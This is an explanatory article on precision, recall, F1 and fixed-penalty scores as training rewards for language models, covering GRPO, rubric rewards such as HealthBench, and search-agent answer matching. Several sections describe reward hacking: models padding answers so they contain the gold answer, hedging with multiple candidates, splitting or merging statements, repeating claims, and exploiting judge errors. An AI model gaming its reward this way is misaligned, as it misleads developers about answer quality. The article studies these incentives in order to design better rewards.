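# Precision, recall and F1 as rewards for language models

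## How counting matches becomes a reward

Precision and recall come from information retrieval, the study of search systems. Precision is the share of returned items that are relevant, and recall is the share of relevant items that are returned. Developers of language models now use the same two fractions as rewards in training. Software counts the matches between a model's answer and a list of things a good answer should contain, then divides the count by the length of the list to get recall or by the length of the answer to get precision. Different answers score well under the two, so the choice between them affects what the model learns to write.

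### Training on a score

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, choosing each at random according to a set of probabilities. The same question therefore produces different answers on different tries. In reinforcement learning, a program samples several of these answers, gives each a numerical reward, and adjusts the model to make the high-reward answers more probable. Researchers call the model being trained the policy.

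Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, is a common way of making the adjustment. For each question, the training program draws a group of answers from the current policy: 64 in the DeepSeekMath experiments, and 16 in those of *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a later model from the same company. It then works out an advantage for each answer. In the simplest form, which the survey *Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Models* (2025) describes, the advantage is the answer's reward minus the group average. DeepSeekMath also divides by the group's standard deviation:

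$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

An update makes an answer's tokens more likely if the answer's advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. GRPO also limits how much the policy gains from shifting a token's probability in one update, and it penalizes the policy for drifting from a reference copy of the model. PPO, an older algorithm, needed a second network to estimate the expected reward. GRPO uses the group's average reward instead, which saves a good deal of computation.

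Suppose four answers earn rewards of 0.8, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.4. Their advantages are about +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. Rewards of 0.61, 0.60, 0.60 and 0.59 give exactly the same advantages, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the difference in scale. So a reward that only slightly favors a habit can still push the policy strongly toward it if little else separates the answers in the group. Every token in an answer also receives the same advantage, so if an above-average answer contains a useless paragraph, the update makes that paragraph more likely too.

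### Precision, recall and the F-measures

Suppose a question has five reference points, which are items a good answer should contain. The policy writes eight statements, and four of them each match a different reference point. Precision is 4/8 = 0.5 and recall is 4/5 = 0.8.

F1 combines the two numbers into one. It is their harmonic mean:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R} = \frac{2 \times 0.5 \times 0.8}{0.5 + 0.8} \approx 0.615$$

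When every match pairs one statement with one reference point, as here, F1 also equals twice the number of matches divided by the combined length of the two lists, or 8/13.

F1 uses the harmonic mean of precision and recall instead of the simpler ordinary average because the harmonic mean stays close to the smaller of the two numbers, so a high recall cannot make up for a precision near zero. The information-retrieval textbook on the Stanford NLP site gives the example of a search engine that returns every document it has. Its recall is 1, so the ordinary average is at least 50%, however useless the results. If one document in 10,000 is relevant, the harmonic mean is 0.02%.

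People do not always care about both equally. In the textbook's examples, someone browsing the web wants every result on the first page to be relevant and has no interest in seeing all the relevant pages that exist, whereas a paralegal will put up with many irrelevant documents in order to miss none. F-beta allows for such preferences:

$$F_\beta = \frac{(1+\beta^2)PR}{\beta^2 P + R}$$

A beta above 1 gives recall more weight, and a beta below 1 gives precision more weight. The answer in the example has higher recall than precision, so it scores 0.714 under F2 and only 0.541 under F0.5. The formula goes back to C. J. van Rijsbergen's 1979 book on information retrieval. As *Reformulating van Rijsbergen's $F_{\beta}$ metric for weighted binary cross-entropy* (2022) recounts, beta is the ratio of recall to precision at which a small gain in either one raises the score by the same amount. In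 the example that ratio is 1.6, so a small gain in precision raises the score more than an equal gain in recall under F1, and less under F2. Whether one more statement raises the score depends on the answer's current precision and recall.

### Where the two lists come from

In mathematics, the gold list (the list of answers known to be right) usually has a single entry. DeepSeek-R1's training rewarded final answers that matched the known correct one. With one gold answer and one final answer, precision and recall are equal, either both 0 or both 1. They can differ when a question has several correct answers.

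Long factual answers seldom come with a gold list, but developers can instead extract an answer's claims and check each one. *Eat Your Precision* (Ryu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reviews several such systems. Min and colleagues (2023) broke generated text into "atomic facts" and measured the fraction supported by a reliable knowledge source. A web search can supply the source. This method gives precision without a gold list, but it cannot give recall, because nothing specifies what the answer should have included. To train models to write clinical notes, Jhaveri and colleagues (2025) checked each note's claims against the source dialogue for precision, extracted claims from the dialogue to measure recall, and used the resulting F1 as the reward.

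For open-ended questions, the reference list is often a rubric. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) defines a rubric as a set of criteria for a given prompt. In its general formula, the reward is a weighted sum of the scores on the criteria. A second language model, the judge, usually decides whether the answer meets each criterion.

To compute recall, the judge checks whether each reference point appears anywhere in the answer, so it doesn't need to analyze the answer's structure. The number of matches (or their total weight) is then divided by the length (or total weight) of the reference list, which is fixed before the policy writes its answer.

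Precision is harder to compute because it requires the number of statements in the answer. Someone has to define what counts as a statement, and software has to split the answer accordingly. Ryu and colleagues use a language model to split each answer into units of roughly one sentence. The model keeps the original wording but replaces pronouns where necessary, so that a grader can assess each unit by itself. It drops greetings, headings and transitions, which assert nothing but would add to the count.

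The choice of unit can change precision considerably. Suppose the four unmatched statements in the eight-statement answer are false. If the splitter joins the false statements in pairs, six units remain and precision rises from 0.5 to 0.67. If it joins each false statement to a true one, four units remain and all of them contain an error. Ryu and colleagues count a unit with any factual error as incorrect, so precision would be zero under their rule. Recall stays at 0.8 in every case because the text has not changed.

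### HealthBench and its scoring

OpenAI's HealthBench, released in 2025, is a widely used rubric for testing how language models handle health conversations. According to Inspect Evals' *HealthBench*, the documentation for an open-source version, 262 physicians from 60 countries worked on the test, which contains 5,000 conversations and more than 48,000 criteria. Each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points. The judge sees the conversation and one criterion at a time, and decides whether the answer meets it.

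In the documentation's example, a woman with type 2 diabetes is about to start insulin and is afraid of needles. An answer earns 5 points for explaining why doctors prescribe insulin, 7 for safety monitoring, 6 for addressing her fear of needles, and 4 for recommending that she consult her healthcare provider about dosing. It loses 8 points for inventing clinical information and 2 for an overly complex explanation. The positive points add up to 22, so an answer that earns all of them and loses none scores 22/22.

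In the large HealthBench sample that *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) used, 28,962 criteria describe content to include and 12,218 describe content to avoid. Whether a criterion's points are positive or negative does not always show which kind it is. *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action* (Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) reproduces a rubric for a bleeding emergency that gives 10 points for telling the user to call for help in the first sentence or two, and takes away 10 for failing to direct the user to emergency services. The second criterion has negative points, but an answer avoids the penalty by including something.

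### Two formulas for a rubric reward

Training on a rubric requires a rule that turns the separate verdicts into one number. Let $w_i$ be the weight of criterion $i$, and let $s_i$ be 1 if the judge finds the criterion met and 0 otherwise. The first common rule, which *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) treats as standard, follows HealthBench. It adds up the weights of all met criteria, negative ones included, divides by the positive total, and clips the result to the range from 0 to 1:

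$$R_{\text{sum}} = \text{clip}_{[0,1]}\left(\frac{\sum_i w_i s_i}{\sum_{i:\,w_i>0} w_i}\right)$$

The second rule gives credit for every negative criterion that the answer avoids:

$$R_{\text{avoid}} = \frac{\sum_{i:\,w_i>0} w_i s_i + \sum_{i:\,w_i<0} |w_i|(1-s_i)}{\sum_i |w_i|}$$

Researchers give credit for avoided pitfalls in different ways. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, word their pitfalls positively ("The response avoids misinformation"), so a response that avoids the error meets the criterion. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026) keeps the negative wording and records an avoided pitfall as 1. For pitfalls, one of the comparison methods in *RuACT* (2026) subtracts the judge's verdict from 1 and uses the absolute value of the weight.

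Applied to the insulin rubric, the two rules give these rewards:

| Answer | Weighted sum, clipped | With credit for avoidance |
|---|---|---|
| Meets all four positive criteria, no faults | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Meets all four, but invents clinical information | 0.64 | 0.75 |
| Only explains why doctors prescribe insulin | 0.23 | 0.47 |
| Blank | 0.00 | 0.31 |
| Explains why, and invents clinical information | 0.00 | 0.22 |

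Under GRPO, the two rules produce identical advantages as long as no answer in the group falls below zero before clipping, even though the rewards in the second column look higher and a blank answer earns 0.31. For any one rubric, the second reward is the unclipped first reward multiplied by one constant, with another constant added, and GRPO's normalization removes both constants.

The two rules differ because only the first clips negative scores to zero. In the last row the points sum to −3, and clipping raises the score to 0, the same as for the blank answer. The first rule therefore rewards a blank answer no more than this harmful one, while the second rewards it more. Published descriptions of HealthBench's own scoring disagree on where clipping applies. Ravichandran and colleagues clip the score of each answer. Inspect Evals clips only the average over all conversations, and *Safety-Preserving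 Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) also allows negative scores for single conversations.

If a rubric has no negative criteria, both rules reduce to the weighted share of criteria met, which Ryu and colleagues call rubric recall.

### From evaluation to training

Rubrics were first used for evaluation. In *Rubric-Based Rewards for RL*, Wolfe describes how the instructions given to judge models gradually became more detailed until they amounted to checklists for individual prompts. Two papers from July 2025 then used such checklists for training.

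Gunjal and colleagues had language models use reference answers to write a rubric of 7 to 20 items for each of about 20,000 medical and 20,000 science prompts. They then trained Qwen2.5-7B using GRPO, with 16 answers per prompt and GPT-4o-mini as the judge. The best version achieved a relative improvement of up to 31% on HealthBench over a model whose reward was a judge's direct rating on a scale of 1 to 10. In that version, the judge read the whole rubric and gave one overall rating, which the researchers call implicit aggregation, rather than counting matches. Explicit aggregation, which adds up separate verdicts with fixed weights, did somewhat less well. They describe it as easier to interpret but potentially brittle.

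The second paper, *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025), turned 130,000 user instructions into weighted lists of yes/no questions. A judge model scored the answer from 0 to 100 on each question. When a short program could check a requirement exactly, such as how many times a letter appears, the researchers averaged its result with the judge's score. They sampled two answers per instruction, kept the 40% of pairs that differed most on at least one question, and trained the model to prefer the answer with the higher weighted average, using direct preference optimization rather than GRPO. Of the methods they compared, only this one improved the model on all five benchmarks. In early runs, the model sometimes wrote a high-level overview of a response instead of the response itself. The researchers suspected reward hacking and added a requirement to every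 checklist that the answer address the request directly, without excessive or off-topic information.

### Reward hacking

Reward hacking means raising the measured reward while the quality it stands for does not rise, or falls. The model need not intend this. If a flawed type of answer happens to score above its group's average, training makes it more common. *DeepSeek-R1* avoided learned reward models for reasoning tasks because such models had proved vulnerable to hacking in large-scale training. With a rubric, the judge may credit a criterion that the answer does not meet, or every verdict may be right while the answer gets worse in some respect that no criterion covers. The reward curve alone does not reveal either problem. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that the curve rises both when answers improve and when the model exploits the judge's errors,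 and it separates the two by having a panel of stronger judges rescore the answers and measuring how much of the newly earned credit the panel rejects.

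## What each metric pays for one more statement

Suppose a policy has written part of an answer and can either stop or add one more statement. The new statement has probability $p$ of matching a reference point that the answer does not yet cover. Whether adding it raises the expected reward depends on the metric. Training reinforces additions that tend to score well, so the policy does not need to calculate any of this.

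Let $N$ be the number of reference points, $k$ the number of statements so far, and $H$ the expected number of matches among those statements. We first assume that $N$ is known, that each statement matches at most one reference point, and that no two statements match the same point.

### The threshold for each metric

Expected recall is $H/N$. The new statement raises it by $p/N$, so any chance above zero is enough. A wrong statement costs nothing.

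Expected precision is $H/k$. Adding the new statement changes it to $(H+p)/(k+1)$, which is higher only if $p$ exceeds $H/k$, the current expected precision. Similarly, a new student raises the class average only by scoring above it. The answer with the highest expected precision contains only the statement most likely to be correct, because adding any less likely statement lowers the average.

For F-beta it helps to use the formula in counts, which Ye, Chai and colleagues (2012) give in *Optimizing F-Measures*. With expected matches in the numerator, it is

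$$F_\beta = \frac{(1+\beta^2)H}{k+\beta^2 N}$$

Apart from the constant in front, this is precision with $\beta^2 N$ added to the denominator, as if the answer already contained that many wrong statements. (Smoothed precision, which adds some other constant there, has the same kind of threshold.) The new statement raises the score when

$$p > \frac{H}{k+\beta^2 N} = \frac{F_\beta}{1+\beta^2}$$

Adding a statement raises expected F1 only if its probability of matching is more than half the answer's current F1. For F0.5 the threshold is 0.8 times the current F0.5, and for F2 it is 0.2 times the current F2. At beta = 0 the threshold is the current precision, and as beta grows it approaches zero, which is the threshold for recall.

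A simpler scheme gives one point for every match and deducts a fixed charge $c$ for every miss. The new statement then changes the expected score by $p - c(1-p)$, which is positive when

$$p > \frac{c}{1+c}$$

A penalty of 1 for a wrong statement sets the threshold at 0.5, and a penalty of 4 sets it at 0.8. The rest of the answer doesn't affect the threshold.

### Eight candidate statements

Suppose a question has five reference points and the policy has eight candidate statements, with probabilities of 0.95, 0.9, 0.7, 0.5, 0.4, 0.25, 0.15 and 0.05 of matching. The best answer of any given length uses the statements most likely to match, so the table adds them in that order. The last column applies a penalty of 0.5 per miss, and bold marks the highest score in each column.

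| Statements | Chance of the last one | Precision | F0.5 | F1 | F2 | Recall | Points with charge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | **0.950** | 0.528 | 0.317 | 0.226 | 0.190 | 0.925 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.925 | 0.712 | 0.529 | 0.420 | 0.370 | 1.775 |
| 3 | 0.70 | 0.850 | **0.750** | 0.638 | 0.554 | 0.510 | 2.325 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.763 | 0.726 | 0.678 | 0.635 | 0.610 | 2.575 |
| 5 | 0.40 | 0.690 | 0.690 | **0.690** | 0.690 | 0.690 | **2.675** |
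| 6 | 0.25 | 0.617 | 0.638 | 0.673 | 0.712 | 0.740 | 2.550 |
| 7 | 0.15 | 0.550 | 0.583 | 0.642 | **0.713** | 0.770 | 2.275 |
| 8 | 0.05 | 0.488 | 0.527 | 0.600 | 0.696 | **0.780** | 1.850 |

The best answer has one statement under precision, three under F0.5, five under F1, seven under F2 and all eight under recall, although the policy's knowledge is the same throughout. The thresholds agree with the table. The best F1 is 0.69, so the threshold is 0.345, which admits the statement with a 40% chance and excludes the one with a 25% chance. For F0.5 the threshold is 0.6, and for F2 it is about 0.14. (All five fractions are equal in the fifth row because an answer with as many statements as there are reference points has equal precision and recall.)

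The F1 column also changes little near its peak. Answers with four, five and six statements score within 0.02 of one another, so the penalty for one statement too many is small.

### F1 rewards worse guesses on harder questions

Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014) proved the F1 rule for classifiers, programs that decide which labels apply to an item, in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*. The proof assumes that the classifier's probabilities are calibrated, so that, for example, labels given a 30% chance apply 30% of the time. Such a classifier gets its highest F1 by predicting every label whose probability is at least half of that F1. Since F1 cannot exceed 1, the threshold is never above 0.5. *An interpretable alternative to the F1 measure* (2023) reaches the same result by setting the derivative of F1 to zero.

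The F1 threshold depends on how well the classifier does overall, and it falls as performance falls. Lipton and colleagues contrast this with ordinary decision rules, where the threshold depends only on the penalties for the two kinds of error. Under F1, a statement is worth adding if its chance of matching is above 34.5% when the F1 is 0.69, or above 10% when the F1 is 0.2.

If the question were much harder and all eight probabilities in the example were a quarter as large, every F1 score in the table would also fall to a quarter of its value. The best answer under F1 would therefore still have five statements, even though fewer than one of them would be right on average and the fifth would have only a 10% chance. With a penalty of 0.5 per wrong statement, the threshold for including a statement would stay at one third. The statement most likely to be right would have a 24% chance, so the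 best answer would contain no statements.

In the extreme case, the policy cannot tell good candidates from bad ones and gives them all the same probability $p$. F1 is then $2kp/(k+N)$, which rises with every added statement, however small $p$ is. Lipton and colleagues prove the corresponding result for classifiers and give an example from tagging biomedical articles with a vocabulary of 26,853 terms. They chose thresholds to maximize the average of the terms' separate F1 scores. The thresholds fell almost to zero for some rare terms about which the classifier had no useful information. The threshold for "Platypus" was about 0.02%, and the system assigned it and other rare terms to more than a third of the test documents. A classifier for that term alone would have had a visibly terrible F1, but the problem did not show in the average over thousands of terms.

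A training reward computed separately for each answer carries a similar risk. On questions the policy knows nothing about, F1 rewards an answer that includes everything that might match. The average reward can still look good if the policy does well on other questions.

F1 has the same effect when a model gives at most one answer per question and the score covers a whole test. OpenAI introduced SimpleQA, a test of 4,326 short factual questions that models may decline to answer, in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024). Its F-score is the harmonic mean of the share of all questions answered correctly and the share of attempted questions answered correctly. Wei, Nguyen and colleagues concede that a model scoring below 50% always gains by guessing when it is at least 50% sure. The F/2 rule gives an even lower threshold. GPT-4o scored 38.4%,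 so any guess with more than a 19% chance of being right would have raised its expected score.

This affected the ranking. GPT-4o answered nearly everything, getting 38.2% of the questions right and 60.8% wrong. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined about a third of them and got 28.9% right and 36.1% wrong, for a slightly lower F-score of 35.0%. With a fixed penalty of more than about 0.38 points per error, Claude would have scored higher. Wei and colleagues suggest a fixed penalty as a metric without this loophole, though they note that the choice of penalty is somewhat arbitrary.

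### When the number of reference points is uncertain

In the example, the F-beta rule is exact because the number of reference points is known to be five. In training, the policy usually does not have that number, so the rule is an approximation. It divides the expected matches by the expected denominator, whereas training responds to the average of F1, which is the expected value of the whole ratio.

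Adding a statement can lower the average F1 even when its chance of matching is more than half that average. Suppose an answer has one statement that is certain to match, and the reference list is equally likely to have one point or nine. F1 is 1 for the short list and 0.2 for the long one, or 0.6 on average. A second statement matches only if the list is long, so its chance is 0.5, well above half of 0.6. Adding it changes the two scores to 0.67 and 0.36, and the average falls to 0.52, because the second statement is wrong when the list is short, which is when a wrong statement lowers F1 most.

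The theoretical worst case is much worse. *On the Bayes-optimality of F-measure maximizers* (2013) proves that a method that wrongly treats the labels as independent can lose almost the entire achievable score when there are many labels. Such cases may be rare. Ye and colleagues show that the best threshold and the best set of predictions become nearly equivalent on large test sets of independent items, and they report that methods assuming independence did at least as well as others in earlier experiments on practical datasets. But a single answer has only a handful of statements, and they are related, so for language models F/2 is better read as a guide to the direction of the incentive than as an exact cutoff.

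### Stating the price of an error

A fixed charge has a fixed threshold, so a developer can choose the threshold and then work out the charge. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) propose doing this openly in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. The instructions for each question would tell the model to answer only if it is more than $t$ confident. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and an error costs $t/(1-t)$. Putting that charge into $c/(1+c)$ gives back $t$. The charge is 1 at a threshold of 0.5 and 9 at a threshold of 0.9. (The paper lists a charge of 2 for 0.75, but its formula gives 3.)

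Ordinary right-or-wrong grading corresponds to $t = 0$, where any guess scores at least as well as abstaining. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined grade this way. They want the instructions to state the threshold so that a single model can adjust its caution to the penalty for a wrong answer. Otherwise the model has to guess how cautious to be, and no level of caution is best for every penalty.

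Schools have long used similar schemes. *Check The Scoreboard* (2026) tried several of them on 31 language models. Its version of negative marking deducts $1/(n-1)$ points for a wrong answer to a question with $n$ options. A blind guess then earns nothing on average, and answering gains points on average only when the chance of being right is above $1/n$. In confidence-based marking, the model also chooses a stake. A low stake earns 1 point for a right answer and loses nothing for a wrong one, a medium stake wins or loses 2, and a high stake wins 3 or loses 6. The medium stake is therefore the best choice when the chance of being right is between two-thirds and 80%, and the high stake is best above 80%. GPT-5 models rarely abstained even when the prompt offered the option, while the weaker Command-R+ often did.

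Training a model to follow a stated threshold has proved difficult. He, He and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, reproduced an earlier attempt in which the model abstained equally often whatever the threshold. They traced the failure partly to GRPO's division by the standard deviation of the rewards in each group of sampled answers. Most groups contained only one or two different rewards. If half the answers in a group are right and half are wrong, their advantages are +1 and −1 whether the penalty for an error is 1 point or 9. The size of the penalty affects the advantages only in groups that contain right answers, wrong answers and abstentions, and such groups were rare.

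He and colleagues stopped dividing by the standard deviation. They also scaled down all the rewards at high thresholds, which keeps large penalties from dominating the updates without changing the thresholds. As the stated threshold rose from 0.1 to 0.9, their 4-billion-parameter model went from abstaining on about 19% of questions to 49%, and its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%. The model had clearly learned to respond to the threshold, but at 0.9 its accuracy was still below the level requested. The normalization problem may affect long answers less, since answers with many statements get more varied rewards.

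Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) had less success. In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, they trained Qwen3-14B on 504 questions at thresholds of 0.6, 0.75 and 0.9, with rewards of $1-t$ for a right answer and $-t$ for a wrong one. None of the reinforcement learning variants they tried produced a consistent gain. They did better by keeping the model unchanged and training a separate selector to predict whether its answers were right. With the selector, the system answered 30.9% of TriviaQA questions and got 14.5% of those wrong, compared with 20.2% and 23.0% for a filter based on the model's own calibrated confidence. On a second dataset, NQ-Open, the selector still scored below a system that never answers. A penalty for errors makes selective answering worthwhile, but the model or selector also has to identify which answers are likely to be right.

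### Whether F1 rewards honest confidence

A scoring rule is proper if reporting one's true probabilities gives the best expected score, and strictly proper if no other report does as well. *Superior Scoring Rules for Probabilistic Evaluation of Single-Label Multi-Class Classification Tasks* (2024) classifies F-measures as proper but not strictly proper. Even that seems generous for answers made of statements, because under F1 the policy never reports a probability. It only includes a statement or leaves it out, and the threshold for including one varies from answer to answer. A statement with a 30% chance of being true is worth including in an answer whose F1 is 0.4, but not in one whose F1 is 0.69. A reader who sees the statement cannot tell how confident the policy was, and the policy may have given it less than a 50% chance of being true.

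F1 does not always give the most probable complete answer the highest expected score either. *From Classification Accuracy to Proper Scoring Rules* (2023) gives an example in which the most probable set of labels contains two labels and has an expected F1 of 0.64, while predicting only one of them gives an expected F1 of 0.67.

Fixed charges can be turned into a reward for honest confidence. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) has the model state its confidence $s$ with its answer, then averages the reward over all possible thresholds, counting the answer only at thresholds below $s$. With rewards of $1-t$ and $-t$, the average is $s - s^2/2$ for a right answer and $-s^2/2$ for a wrong one. Doubling it gives

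$$R = v - (s-v)^2$$

where $v$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The squared term is the Brier score, a standard measure of error in probability forecasts. If the answer's true chance of being right is $q$, the expected reward is $2qs - s^2$, which is highest at $s = q$. Honesty is therefore the best policy, and the only best one.

*Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) also combines correctness with a Brier term, and considers the worry that a model might give answers that are certain to be wrong and state zero confidence to get a perfect calibration score. The formula removes the incentive to do this, because such an answer gets a reward of 0, while an answer with chance $q$ of being correct gets $q^2$ on average if the model states its confidence as $q$.

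### What an empty answer earns

An empty answer scores 0 on recall, the lowest possible score, so the policy can't do worse by writing something. The same is true of F1 when the reference list has at least one point. Before the first statement, F1 and the threshold for adding a statement are both 0, so even a wild guess is worth making.

With precision, an empty answer scores 0/0, so the developer has to assign it a value. If it counts as 1, no answer can score higher than an empty one, and any answer that might contain an error scores lower on average. If it counts as 0, the best answer is the one statement the model is surest of. The developer can also leave empty answers out of the average, as SimpleQA does when it reports accuracy on attempted questions. A model could then maximize its score by answering only the one question it is surest of.

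F1 has the same gap when the reference list is empty, for instance when a question has no valid answer. Under the formulas in *On the Bayes-optimality of F-measure maximizers*, an empty answer then scores 1 and any other answer scores 0. Suppose the policy has one candidate statement, which is either the only reference point, with probability $p$, or wrong because the list is empty. Stating it scores $p$ on average and an empty answer scores $1-p$, so the probability threshold for making the first statement is 0.5 instead of 0.

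With a fixed penalty, an empty answer scores 0 and a bad answer scores less, so empty answers need no special convention. An empty answer is best whenever every candidate statement is below the threshold.

### Repeating, splitting and merging statements

So far, we have treated each statement as a fixed unit that matches its own reference point or nothing. In practice, the policy can change the counts by dividing its text differently, without changing the information. Suppose an answer to a question with five reference points has three right statements and two wrong ones. The table shows how its score changes under different edits and counting rules, with a penalty of 1 point per miss.

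| Edit, and how the software counts it | Precision | Recall | F1 | Points with charge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original answer | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 1 |
| Repeat a right statement; the repeat counts as right | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.63 | 2 |
| Repeat a right statement; the repeat counts as a miss | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0 |
| Split each right statement into two; both halves count as right | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 4 |
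| Merge the two wrong statements | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 2 |
| Merge a wrong statement with a right one; the result counts as wrong | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0 |
| Merge a wrong statement with a right one; the result counts as right | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 2 |

Recall is the same in every row. The other scores reward a policy for splitting its high-confidence claims into many short statements and combining its low-confidence claims into a few long ones.

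Repetition can raise precision and F1 only up to a limit. If every repeat counts as right, precision approaches 1, but recall stays at 0.6, so F1 cannot rise above 0.75. With a fixed penalty, each repeat adds another full point and the total has no upper limit, which makes this reward easier to exploit by repetition than F1.

If each reference point can count only once, a policy gains nothing by repeating a statement or by splitting one that matches a single reference point. Repetition also lowers the reward if the software counts the extra statements as misses. That can be unfair to a good answer, since a policy that explains one reference point in two true sentences loses as much as one that explains it in one sentence and adds a false one. Discarding repeats before counting avoids the penalty but requires software that can recognize paraphrases.

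Even if each reference point can be matched only once, two false claims in one sentence still count as one error. A splitter that breaks every sentence into single claims would count them separately, but any true sentences it splits would also add correct statements, which would push precision back up.

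## Short answers, answer lists and tool calls

Search agents are language models that can query a search engine before they answer. Developers usually train them on public sets of questions with short answers, such as a name or a date. Many of these questions are multi-hop, meaning the agent has to find one fact before it knows what to search for next. The agent puts its final answer between two tags, and a program compares that text with the gold answer. Several teams have trained the same model under different comparison rules, so their experiments test the incentives derived above fairly directly.

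### Four matching rules

The program usually converts the agent's answer and the gold answer to lowercase and removes punctuation before comparing them. Exact match then gives a reward of 1 if the two are identical and 0 otherwise. Containment, also called cover exact match, gives a reward of 1 if the gold answer appears anywhere in the agent's answer.

Word F1 gives partial credit for shared words. Song, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *R1-Searcher*, write it as

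$$F_1^{\text{word}} = \frac{2 \cdot IN}{PN + RN}$$

where $PN$ is the number of words in the agent's answer, $RN$ the number in the gold answer, and $IN$ the number they share. Answer F1 applies the same formula to whole answers, for questions that may have several. Zhang, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *A²SEARCH*, count how many gold answers the agent's list matches exactly:

$$\text{AnsF1} = \frac{2 \cdot \text{hits}}{\text{preds} + \text{refs}}$$

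Here $\text{preds}$ is the number of answers the agent lists and $\text{refs}$ the number of gold answers.

One of the test questions in *R1-Searcher* asks when the last king from Britain's House of Hanover died. The gold answer is "20 June 1837". The first three rules would score some possible answers as follows:

| Answer | Exact match | Containment | Word F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 June 1837 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
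| June 20, 1837 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| He died on 20 June 1837 | 0 | 1 | 0.67 |
| 20 June 1836 | 0 | 0 | 0.67 |
| 20 June 1837 or 26 June 1830 | 0 | 1 | 0.60 |
| 29 January 1820 | 0 | 0 | 0.00 |

Under exact match, the agent does best by giving its single most likely answer in the wording the dataset's annotators probably used, because one extra word loses the whole reward. Containment is recall with one reference point. It doesn't limit the answer's length, so the easiest way to satisfy it is to name every candidate.

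Word F1 penalizes extra words, but it also gives partial credit to wrong answers that share words with the right one. In the table, the answer with the wrong year scores as high as a correct sentence. An agent that knows only the month can write "June" and score 0.5. Hedging can also raise the average score. If two candidates are equally long and share no words, naming both scores about 0.67 when either is right. If their chances of being right are 50% and 40%, naming both scores 0.60 on average, compared with 0.50 for naming only the likelier one.

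Answer F1 gives no credit for a near miss, because each listed answer either matches a gold answer or doesn't. But it treats hedging the same way word F1 does. With one gold answer, a list that includes it earns 0.67 if it has two answers and 0.18 if it has ten, so the best list contains only the candidates above the F1 threshold.

### Containment and overlong answers

Song and colleagues compared exact match, containment and word F1 as rewards for Qwen-2.5-7B-Base. Their method trains in two stages. In the first, the model receives 0.5 for searching at least once and 0.5 for correct formatting, whatever it answers. In the second, the answer reward replaces the search reward, and a formatting error reduces the reward by 2 points.

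With containment as the reward, the model often wrote long responses that contained the right answer along with extraneous information, which this reward encourages. This did little harm to the test scores, however. On average over three multi-hop datasets, the final answer contained the gold answer 59.5% of the time after training on containment and 60.6% after training on word F1. The gap was slightly wider under exact match, at 50.5% and 53.0%.

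Sun, Qiao and colleagues (2025) describe a similar problem in *ZEROSEARCH* with a reward they call "exact match". They train search agents without a search engine, using a second language model to write simulated search results. In preliminary experiments with this reward, the policy wrote excessively long answers, which were more likely to contain the correct one.

Strict exact match cannot reward this, because an answer with anything added scores 0. The description fits containment. Sun and colleagues evaluate their finished models with strict exact match but never state which rule they used in those early training runs, so containment is an inference. It seems by far the most likely explanation, so *ZEROSEARCH* should not count as evidence that exact match produces long answers.

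Sun and colleagues solved the problem by switching to word F1. They added no reward for formatting because the model already produced well-formed responses. The training reward rose steadily for models from two families.

### Exact match against word F1

The evidence on containment is consistent, but three studies disagree about whether word F1 is better than exact match. The table gives each trained model's average exact-match accuracy in percent and shows which reward led to longer final answers and which to longer outputs overall.

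| Study | Model size | Trained on word F1 | Trained on exact match | Longer final answers | Longer whole outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Song and colleagues | 7B | 53.0 | 36.3 | not reported | word F1 |
| Xu and colleagues | 7B | 39.1 | 42.2 | word F1 | not reported |
| Jayadas and colleagues | 0.8B | 30.5 | 27.1 | not reported | exact match |

In the *R1-Searcher* comparison, F1 leads by almost 17 points, but most of the difference comes from two of the three datasets. On HotpotQA, the model trained on exact match was only 3 points behind. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, it scored 29.0%, against 55.4% for F1. Such an uneven gap may mean that one training run went partly wrong, and there was only one run per reward. The rewards also had different scales. Exact match gave +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, while F1 ranged from 0 to 1, so changing the matching rule also changed the size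 of the answer reward relative to the formatting penalty.

Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *How to Train Your Deep Research Agent?*, got the opposite result. They used Search-R1, an earlier recipe for training search agents, to train two sizes of Qwen2.5 with PPO, and tested the models on seven question-answering datasets. The 7B model trained on F1 had an average exact-match accuracy of 0.391, compared with 0.422 for the one trained on exact match. Its average word F1 was also lower, at 0.471 against 0.496, even though it was trained on F1. The 3B model trained on exact match also scored higher on both metrics, but by less than 0.01.

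Jayadas, Plaat and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents*, ran the most careful of the three comparisons, though on a much smaller model, Qwen3.5-0.8B. They used GRPO with five answers per question and trained with each reward on three random seeds. The rewards were exact match, word F1, and word F1 with a floor of 0.1 for well-formed answers that shared no words with the gold answer. After at most 180 training steps, the exact-match model was the worst of the three for every seed. Its average accuracy was 0.271, against 0.305 for F1 and 0.307 for F1 with the floor. The untrained model scored 0.092.

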